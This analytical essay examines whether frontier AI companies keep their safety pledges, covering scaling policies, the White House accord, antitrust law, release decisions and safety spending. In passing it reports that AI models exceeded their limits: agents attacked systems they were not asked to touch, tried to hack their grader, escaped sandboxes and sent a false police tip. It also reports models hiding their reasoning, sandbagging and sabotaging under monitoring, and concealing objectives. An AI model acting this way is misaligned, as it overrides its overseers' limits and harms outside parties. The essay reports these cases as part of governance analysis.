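They compare three options the company had. It could keep the pledge and pause when required, falling behind its rivals. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would give it an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the pledge and say why. They prefer the last because they think an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep. Neither they nor Karnofsky had expected such a policy to make a company pause for long.

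The old policy, though, started from strong safeguards, which Anthropic could weaken if rivals were careless. The new one starts from weaker safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The two policies could give much the same result if Anthropic had perfect information about its rivals, but it admits that it often won't have enough to tell which situation it is in. That uncertainty used to be a reason to keep the strong safeguards and is now a reason to carry on without them.

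The pledge also had some force because breaking it would have been embarrassing, even if nobody expected a long pause. Williams and Freund think releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators. If Anthropic instead said in a Risk Report that the danger was unacceptably high and justified releasing the model anyway, the reaction would probably be milder. They conclude that Anthropic has become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

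Some critics object less to the new policy than to how people at Anthropic described the old one. They say employees repeatedly told them that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out, and they say people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving that impression, but he replies that the company could always revise the policy and that he has seen few concrete examples of who promised what to whom.

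The written policies support Karnofsky on the narrow point, since Anthropic never promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did. But a footnote was a poor place for the most important condition. If a strong reading of its promise helps a company recruit or gain public trust, the company has some duty to correct that reading before it relies on the weaker one. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to do this, and think it can win back trust only by following the new policy.

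They also suggest promises that Anthropic could still easily make without any action from its rivals, such as minimum staffing or funding for its roadmap goals, or a rule that the board must approve any model above a certain level of capability.

### What other companies promise about their rivals

OpenAI once went further than Anthropic. In its old charter, it promised to help a careful rival that was close to AGI, and so offered to accept the outcome in the payoff table in which the rival wins. Such a promise removes the rival's fear that slowing down would let OpenAI overtake it. OpenAI's newer principles leave the promise out.

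In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

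Google DeepMind was less specific. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended some safeguards to the whole industry because they would do little good unless everyone adopted them. It wrote that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic, the leader in safety frameworks, took a similar position a year later.

OpenAI's conditions, particularly the duty to admit the change, are better than an unconditional right to match competitors. Still, such clauses let the least careful company influence everyone's standards. Suppose three companies have safeguards that an expert would rate 8, 7 and 3 out of 10. If the one rated 3 releases a dangerous model, the other two may both lower their safeguards to 4 and still truthfully say that they are more careful.

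By contrast, Anthropic has promised to adopt a competitor's better safeguards, and Williams and Freund hope that other companies will make the same promise. But it covers only safeguards that are no more burdensome for Anthropic than for the competitor, and Anthropic needn't delay anything to adopt them.

A company's promise to match careful competitors could do more if every company made it. No company could then exploit another's restraint without breaking its promise. Yet they could all keep the promise while racing, because none would have a careful rival to match. One company would have to hold back first, or all of them would have to start together, and each would need a way to check that the others had held back.

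### Amodei's plan to slow down together

By the summer of 2026, slowing down together had much wider support inside the industry, as the employees' letter to the US government in July showed. Amodei, who had signed the letter, published his own plan in September.

One of Amodei's reasons was the break-in at Hugging Face. He describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, which nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the system grading their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

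He also asks every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe ones have occurred across the industry. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed an incident during testing.

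These events weaken Karnofsky's argument about the grey zone. In February, a company that paused would have had only ambiguous test results to show the public. By September, it could have pointed to attacks on real computers by a rival's models and by its own. A pause would still have hurt the company, but it would have been much easier to explain.

Amodei didn't propose one, however. What he calls pacing means taking enough time to make models safe while training continues, with outsiders to confirm it. His plan has three parts:

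- Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

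Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators unilaterally, and by November it had begun working with some. It asked governments to require the same of other companies. It did not offer to slow its own progress while rivals carried on, and the limits on pace depend entirely on others agreeing to them.

Embedded evaluators could make an agreement to slow down possible, though they don't slow anything down directly. Suppose the firms play the game in the original table every month. As long as both hold back, each gets 3 a month. A firm that secretly goes on gets 4 a month until its rival finds out, and 1 a month after that, because the rival goes on too. Suppose each firm also values each month's payoff 10 percent less than the previous month's, perhaps because the race might end. A firm then gains by cheating only if it can keep the cheating secret for at least 11 months. If the firms discount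 by 30 percent a month, four months of secrecy are enough.

So restraint can last even in a prisoner's dilemma if the firms can catch cheating quickly and respond. Restraint becomes harder to sustain as the race nears its end, when future cooperation matters less and a short lead may decide the outcome. The evaluators would also have to tell someone outside the company what they found, because rivals can't respond to findings they never see.

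Amodei notes that banks offer some precedent, because regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside their staff. Those supervisors represent a government with power over the bank. Evaluators invited by an AI company can expose a broken promise, but the company could ask them to leave.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and an agreement to release better products more slowly looks a lot like one.

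On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that includes xAI. They allege that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. To win, they would have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Courts have generally required more evidence than similar behaviour, and executives can make similar speeches because they have read the same alarming reports.

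A real agreement to slow down would be much harder to defend. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that stopped engineers from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The court rejected this argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would have to make a similar argument, though about a far greater danger. Encouragement from officials wouldn't necessarily protect them either. In 1940 the court rejected that defence from oil companies that had propped up petrol prices.

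Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman replied that safety work need not wait for one, the Associated Press reports. Each is right about a different kind of work. Companies can invite evaluators, publish test methods and improve their own safeguards without agreeing on how fast to advance, and they can usually develop technical standards together. But without protection from Congress, few lawyers would advise a company to agree with its rivals to limit the capability of new models.

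If an antitrust waiver lets companies discuss how quickly to release models, they could also find ways to keep prices high or small competitors out in the name of safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help with meetings and shared tests, but it can't stop a private lawsuit, so it probably wouldn't be enough for a joint limit on progress.

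Antitrust law doesn't excuse a company from acting alone, however, because it can delay its own model without permission from competitors or the government. The law also generally lets competitors lobby together, so they may jointly ask Congress for a law that slows them all down, even where an agreement among themselves to slow down would be legally risky.

### The White House accord

Eleven days after the lawsuit, the heads of several of the same companies met at the White House, where President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed instead of Altman.

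Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the text, which bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signers agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and to stop models from hacking into systems.
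- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but committed to them whether or not that happened.

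The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

Amodei's description is more accurate. None of the four layers obliges a company to slow down, and the signers set no level of danger at which anyone must stop. They wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which leaves each firm to decide how careful to be. This is nearly the opposite of Amodei's proposal for common limits. In the Seoul commitments of 2024, five of the same companies had at least promised in principle not to develop a model whose risks they couldn't keep within bounds,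 and Nvidia joined later.

The companies had already adopted several of the accord's measures, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026). For example, leading laboratories already had controls meant to stop their models from launching attacks, but these controls don't always work. The OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face break-in got past an internal mechanism that was supposed to keep it off the web.

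The independent auditors are the most useful part of the accord for a company that would hold back if it trusted its rivals. But they report to the company's own board, and the companies didn't promise to show the auditors' findings to competitors or the public. An auditor also needs only enough access to assess the controls, whereas Amodei wanted evaluators to work inside the company with access like an employee's. Both could catch a broken safeguard, but the evaluators would be more likely to notice a company secretly speeding up.

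Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, stress that all six signers of the accord are American companies and that their commitments are voluntary. No Chinese developer signed, and Amodei has given competition from authoritarian states as a main reason not to stop. The accord could still help if the American companies trust each other and have a large enough lead to use some of it for safety.

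### From promises to a law

In November Amodei moved from voluntary coordination towards legislation, proposing a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing at the frontier. Such a law would bind companies that don't want to slow down, protect careful ones from being overtaken by American rivals, and avoid the antitrust problem because the government would set the limits.

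He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them over time. This is more than most companies have offered, but it is not yet a commitment. The hardest test is whether Anthropic would obey a limit on its own pace before the law required rivals to do the same.

Amodei wants the United States to work with China on safety while keeping its export controls on advanced chips. The controls are meant to slow Chinese developers, which would give American companies more time to be careful, but they may also make the Chinese government less willing to trust an American proposal to slow down together. He also welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Each government would hear about the other's accidents, but the hotline would not limit either country's progress.

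## Do release and spending decisions match stated principles?

A law on pacing is still only a proposal, and AI companies decide every few weeks what to train, release and pay for. Observers can compare each decision with the company's earlier promises and with what an indifferent firm would have done. An indifferent firm obeys the law and protects its reputation but gives no weight to the deaths of strangers.

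### Releases held back or restricted

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, but did not release it. TIME later reported that the company wanted to do more safety testing and feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. A company indifferent to these risks would have had a strong reason to launch first. But Anthropic was a young company with few customers, and it had published no rule on releases, so it was not keeping a promise by waiting. The delay also did little to slow the race, because OpenAI started it within months.

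By May 2025 Anthropic had a rule for when to add safeguards. Its testers couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, so it activated its ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for proof. It released the model the same day with filters in place. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. If running a model cost $10 billion a year, that share would be about $500 million. No law required the filters then, and he noted that some competitors had none. A firm indifferent to the harm itself might eventually have added them, since a massacre traced to its product could ruin it, but it would probably have waited for clearer evidence.

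In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer the public a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave access and up to $100 million in credits to a few dozen organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets no threshold for hacking ability, so withholding the model was more than Anthropic had promised.

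The restriction cost Anthropic sales, though perhaps fewer than it seems, because large models are expensive to run and a company short of chips gives up less by turning customers away. The chosen organisations also included some of the richest technology companies in the world, and the announcement was excellent publicity. A firm indifferent to the risks might therefore have accepted a short restriction. Anthropic has since made such restrictions a regular practice. On September 1 it launched Claude Fable 5.1 alongside a Mythos 5.1 reserved for selected organisations, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

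Google announced a capable chatbot, LaMDA, in 2021 but declined to release it, partly because executives worried about unsafe and inaccurate answers. After ChatGPT appeared, the *New York Times* reported on an internal presentation in which Google said it could "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Google released a chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. The danger was mostly to Google's reputation rather than to humanity, but the case shows how quickly competition can change the level of risk a company considers acceptable.

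Google's more recent restrictions are harder to interpret. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in an independent ranking in October 2026, only selected users could try it. Companies restrict access to new models for safety, but also to find bugs or save computing power.

### GPT-6 Astra and OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the best-documented case of a model reaching the top level of its developer's own safety framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet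 a Critical standard.

The company had not worked out what those safeguards would be, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the document, pointed out. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the text before any of its models became that capable. Events in the summer of 2026 moved faster than the update:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
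| July, after the Hugging Face break-in | Paused some frontier training for two weeks |
| August 7 | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical abilities in Astra, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, and announced changes to the framework |
| August 28 | Restarted the large run |
| September 1 | Rated Astra Critical |
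| September 3 | Released Astra, with limits on advanced cyber work |
| November 5 | Introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised version for security researchers |
| Mid-November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused only the work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls. OpenAI could argue that those controls were the missing safeguards, and that its duty to halt therefore ended almost as soon as it began. The framework doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to approve or even see the standard.

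This reading is defensible, but it means OpenAI wrote the standard in the same weeks it had to meet it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was still in progress. Neither the announcement of the Critical rating two weeks later nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch mentions a new version. The company therefore doesn't appear to have updated the framework in time, though it had expected to.

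OpenAI's earlier release rule might have been harder to satisfy than its current one. Before April 2025, the company had said it would not release a model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Its leaders now judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

Even so, OpenAI changed its practices in response to the findings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company began using automated monitors to check Astra's actions and written reasoning whenever the model used tools. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

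Customers faced drawbacks too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the new checks may slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the limits would prevent some businesses and agencies from finding weaknesses in their own systems.

A firm indifferent to existential risk would have done part of this. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's test agents had escaped from their environments at least three times in three weeks. A company whose software breaks into other people's computers risks lawsuits and the loss of its own secrets, so it has ordinary reasons to improve its security. The two-week training pause also followed the break-in rather than the Critical rating, so it is better evidence that OpenAI reacts to incidents than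 that it obeys thresholds.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which requires more precautions than a High rating. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for the previous model, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In OpenAI's own tests, the model broke out of a protected browser and took control of a hardened operating system. The company could have emphasised Irregular's finding on hardened targets and chosen High, although a Critical rating also advertises how powerful the model is.

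OpenAI released Astra with weaknesses that bear more directly on existential risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected. These abilities weaken monitoring, one of the main safeguards that OpenAI had just spent so much to install.

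OpenAI answers that Astra is also less inclined to misbehave. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model tried to attack surrounding systems instead of solving its task in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to stress a caution that should have been in the original, namely that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, partly because models can recognise when they are being tested.

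The release of GPT-6.2 Astra about ten weeks later suggests that the Critical level now determines which safeguards a model needs and no longer stops development. On December 1 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, with safeguards off, both Astra models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. At that price, public safety depends heavily on the safeguards that the institute switched off for the test.

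### Models released before their safety documents

In several cases in 2025, companies released a model first and explained its safety later, if at all:

| Model | Released | Safety document | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Deep Research | February 2 | System card in late February | About 3 weeks |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 25 | Short model card in mid-April | About 3 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 14 | No system card | – |
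| xAI's Grok 4 | July 9 | Model card in August | About 6 weeks |

In 2023, OpenAI and Google promised the White House that they would publish reports on the safety tests for every significant new public model. Both later relied on the wording of that promise to release a model without a full report. Google called the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and said full documentation would come with general availability, although anyone could already use the model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need its own system card.

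In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The signatories promised public transparency but set no deadline, so Google may have complied with the wording. But a safety report is most useful before people start using the model, so it is much less useful if the developer can publish it at any time.

xAI had made no White House promise, but it had signed at Seoul. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called its handling of Grok 4 "completely irresponsible". He worked for a competitor, as did some of the other critics. A year later he was publicly proud of OpenAI's caution over Astra. In each case his complaint or praise was about something outsiders could check.

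A late document doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. The company also gains very little from the delay, perhaps saving a few days of staff time and avoiding the embarrassment of publishing a bad result. That makes these cases more telling, because the companies missed promises that would have been very easy to keep. An indifferent firm would behave in much the same way when no law set a deadline.

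The evidence of pressure on the tests themselves is better. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date, and that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the date was fixed before the results came in, an ordinary finding probably could not have changed it.

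Publishing a system card on time is no longer evidence of voluntary care, because SB 53 now requires it. OpenAI (2026) itself distinguished legal compliance from voluntary practice in May, when it published a separate governance framework to show how its practices meet Californian and European law. It described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond the legal requirements. The law required the same-day system card for Astra, but not the slowdown in training.

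### OpenAI's 20 percent promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured up to then, over the next four years. This is still the most specific spending promise a frontier AI company has made about existential risk.

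Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had never kept its 20 percent compute pledge. People familiar with the team's work told the magazine that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's share of compute never came close to 20 percent. Leike resigned that month and wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left too, and OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it.

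The promise was smaller than it sounded, even if OpenAI had kept it. It covered 20 percent of a fixed amount, while the company's total computing power was growing fast. Suppose the total tripled every year. If the team received its full allocation every year, its share of the total would have been

$$\frac{20\%}{3} \approx 6.7\%$$

after one year, 2.2 percent after two, and about 0.25 percent after four. If the 20 percent was a total to be spread over the four years, each year's amount would have been only a quarter of that.

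In August 2024 Sam Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". This resembles the earlier promise but covers a different kind of work. Filters for teenagers and protection against spam could count towards it, while research on controlling superhuman systems might receive very little. OpenAI hasn't published accounts that would let anyone check either promise.

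A firm indifferent to existential risk could easily have made the 2023 promise, because the promise immediately attracted researchers and good publicity. Keeping it came later and required scarce chips that were also needed for products.

### Why safety spending is hard to measure

No frontier AI company publishes a full breakdown of its safety spending, and the best public figures on safety staff are old and incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had reduced the number of people working on AGI safety there from about 30 to about 16. At the same time, Google DeepMind's safety researchers reported that their team had grown by 39 percent in 2023 and another 37 percent in the first part of 2024. These growth rates are less useful than a headcount because they don't show how large the team was.

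Part of the difficulty is that companies can draw the boundary around safety wherever they like. Imagine a firm that spends $10 billion a year on computing power, including these items:

| Activity | Spending | Running total as a share of all computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research on controlling future systems | $0.2 billion | 2% |
| Training current models to refuse harmful requests and follow instructions | $0.8 billion | 10% |
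| Filters and monitoring | $1 billion | 20% |
| Protection against theft and intruders | $0.5 billion | 25% |

The firm could truthfully report spending 2 percent or 25 percent on safety. The lower figure leaves out work that reduces real danger, and the higher one includes work that customers would demand anyway, such as making a chatbot follow instructions, which makes it both safer and easier to sell. A 20 percent overhead for monitoring Astra, if counted as safety, could greatly increase OpenAI's reported safety spending without funding any new alignment experiments.

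Spending also measures effort rather than results. A cheap experiment that reveals a dangerous flaw may be worth more than an expensive one that confirms a known result. Some safety work also increases capabilities, and people can reasonably disagree about which effect is larger.

Still, rough categories would be much better than nothing. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked companies to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethics. Outsiders can't say with confidence how far short companies fall. Companies could report computing power and staff separately for each kind of work, using the same definitions every year, and auditors could check the figures, as they already do with far more complicated accounts.

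### Capital and computing commitments

Companies publicise their spending on growth much more readily. Altman said in late 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The Next Web reported that by October 2026, Bloomberg had counted more than $3 trillion in future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. That total includes some items unrelated to AI.

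According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. The comparison exaggerates the burden if revenue keeps growing quickly, but it shows how much the company is relying on that growth.

Such commitments make caution more expensive. Suppose the $800 billion is due evenly over ten years, or about $1.5 billion a week. If half of the chips are for training, a two-week training pause would leave about $1.5 billion worth of them unused for that purpose. The real loss would be smaller, because the company could use them to serve customers or run safety experiments. But a two-year pause would lead investors and suppliers to ask whether they would get their money back.

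Cash has the opposite effect. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand before its shares went on sale. On the same invented schedule, that would cover about 20 months of payments with no revenue. Anthropic could therefore afford to pause for several months. It keeps choosing to depend on growth, although the founders would say that a smaller company couldn't stay at the frontier.

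The decisions to raise money and buy chips are as consistent with ordinary ambition as with the view that careful companies need to lead, since a firm indifferent to existential risk would have made them too. They would be better evidence of caution if the contracts let the company delay or cancel orders after a worrying safety finding. Such terms would cost extra, and a company that had bought them would have good reason to tell the public.

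### Automating AI research

Companies' conduct departs most from their warnings when they use AI to build better AI. In its scaling policy, Anthropic treats a model that doubles the speed of AI progress as the most dangerous kind, and Amodei wants a law to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Yet Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making this kind of automation the core business plan. By his account, the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals without such automation.

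Nolan quotes Anthropic's statement in the same prospectus that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Anthropic warns that if those models are misaligned, they could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into the training of their successors. It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result.

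Anthropic is handing safety research to systems whose loyalty it expects will be harder to check. A firm indifferent to the risk would do the same if it believed its business depended on doing so. Anthropic can answer, as it usually does, that stopping alone would let others take the lead. That answer is consistent with what it now promises, but it also means its stated fear has had little visible effect on its central business decision.

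OpenAI's framework applies the same rule of halting at the Critical level to AI self-improvement. A model reaches that level if, for example, it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. Astra scored 78 percent on a test built from 41 real bugs in OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. That was below the score OpenAI treats as a sign of the High level, one step below Critical. If OpenAI repeats what it did with Astra, it could reach Critical, write the missing standard within a few weeks and carry on.

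### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic made the most public sacrifice of 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, uses it had already ruled out. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In February, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit.

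The military contract was worth up to $200 million, little more than 1 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone. The designation threatened much more revenue, because defence contractors might also have to stop using Claude. Anthropic's executives told a court in March that the designation could reduce the company's revenue for the year by billions of dollars. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech. In September, a divided appeals court upheld the designation. Nolan reports that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and that it warns investors of "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome.

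OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Altman said it contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons, though critics doubted that the wording was as strict. Google had removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance a year earlier. Anthropic held its position even though its competitors gave it no reason to.

Anthropic also benefited from the refusal. Its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, and many AI researchers at other companies supported Anthropic. The company couldn't have counted on either, so the refusal is good evidence that it will risk a lot of money for a principle. The refusal is weaker evidence of how the company would act on existential risk, though autonomous weapons are somewhat related to losing control of AI.

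### Cutting off the internet

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. According to Fortune, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

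Without the live internet, Anthropic has to test its models in simulations, which take time to build and may miss behaviour that appears only on real sites. But even a firm indifferent to safety might well have accepted these drawbacks, because intruding on government computers can be a crime and the report came less than three weeks before Anthropic published its prospectus. OpenAI had reacted similarly after the Hugging Face break-in, pausing research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Both companies imposed their strictest controls after their models had already affected outsiders.

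### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On the same day as Anthropic's report, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and it called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

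The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak told the Associated Press that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with the outside evaluator METR, and said talking to METR was his job. The researchers said in a letter that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

OpenAI's framework gives employees a way to raise concerns about violations and provides for outside testing of dangerous models. Neither promise lets researchers share whatever they like, and a responsible company has to protect details that could help attackers. But a company could also use a confidentiality rule to get rid of inconvenient employees. The public evidence doesn't show which happened here, because it leaves out the messages to METR and the full findings of the investigation.

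OpenAI could let someone independent read both and publish a conclusion. Until it does, the dismissals mainly show that outside evaluation depends on employees who can lose their jobs if their employer decides they handled it badly. That weakens evaluation even if OpenAI was right to dismiss these three, because their former colleagues can't be sure what would get them dismissed too.

### The pattern, and the cases nobody sees

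The companies have been most willing to restrict who can use a model and what users can do with it. Release delays have lasted weeks or, for the first Claude, months. No company in these cases permanently gave up a frontier model because of the danger. Companies showed the most restraint over familiar harms that somebody could be blamed for, such as hacking or biological weapons, and the least where caution would have taken resources away from growth for years, as with OpenAI's 20 percent promise and the automation of research.

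Anthropic and OpenAI have both paid for safety measures that no law required, so neither behaves like a completely indifferent firm. But they have usually kept the cost low enough to stay competitive, as one would expect from companies that care about the risk but care more about remaining at the frontier.

The public record may be misleading, because a company can announce its careful decisions, while careless ones come out through leaks, former employees and attacks on other people's computers. Suppose a company makes ten careful decisions and ten careless ones. If it announces eight of the careful ones and journalists discover three of the careless ones, 73 percent of the decisions the public knows about are careful, compared with 50 percent of all its decisions.

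The public record can also understate how often companies act on their principles. A company that abandons a dangerous experiment may not announce it, because doing so would reveal to competitors what it had been trying to do. Journalists also have more reason to report a broken promise than a kept one.

Differences in openness also distort comparisons between companies. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they publish long reports and have employees who talk to the press. DeepSeek publishes far less about its safety decisions, so the lack of similar embarrassments there is not evidence that it is more careful. Evaluators working inside every company could record decisions that never become public, such as withholding a model or not acting on a warning.

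## Can a company's legal form make it weigh the risk?

An evaluator can record a dangerous decision, but reversing it takes power over the company. In a corporation, the board of directors holds that power, and it hires and fires the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs what their directors may and must do about existential risk.

### What the directors of an ordinary company may do

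Delaware's courts follow the business judgment rule, under which judges don't second-guess a decision that directors made with care and without a conflict of interest. Suppose an ordinary company's board cancels the $20 billion release in the worked example, and a shareholder sues. The directors can say that an accident would ruin the company's reputation or bring harsh regulation. If they studied the evidence and had nothing personal to gain, they will almost certainly win, as they would have if they had approved the release.

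The directors have to connect their caution to the shareholders' long-term interests. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence at Craigslist, the classified-advertising website, because the directors had adopted it to protect the site's public-service culture rather than the company's value. A board that said it had cancelled the release purely to save strangers' lives would take a similar legal risk.

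Directors have less freedom when someone offers to buy the whole company for cash. The law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter in 2022, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. He argues that the directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by refusing the offer, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation.

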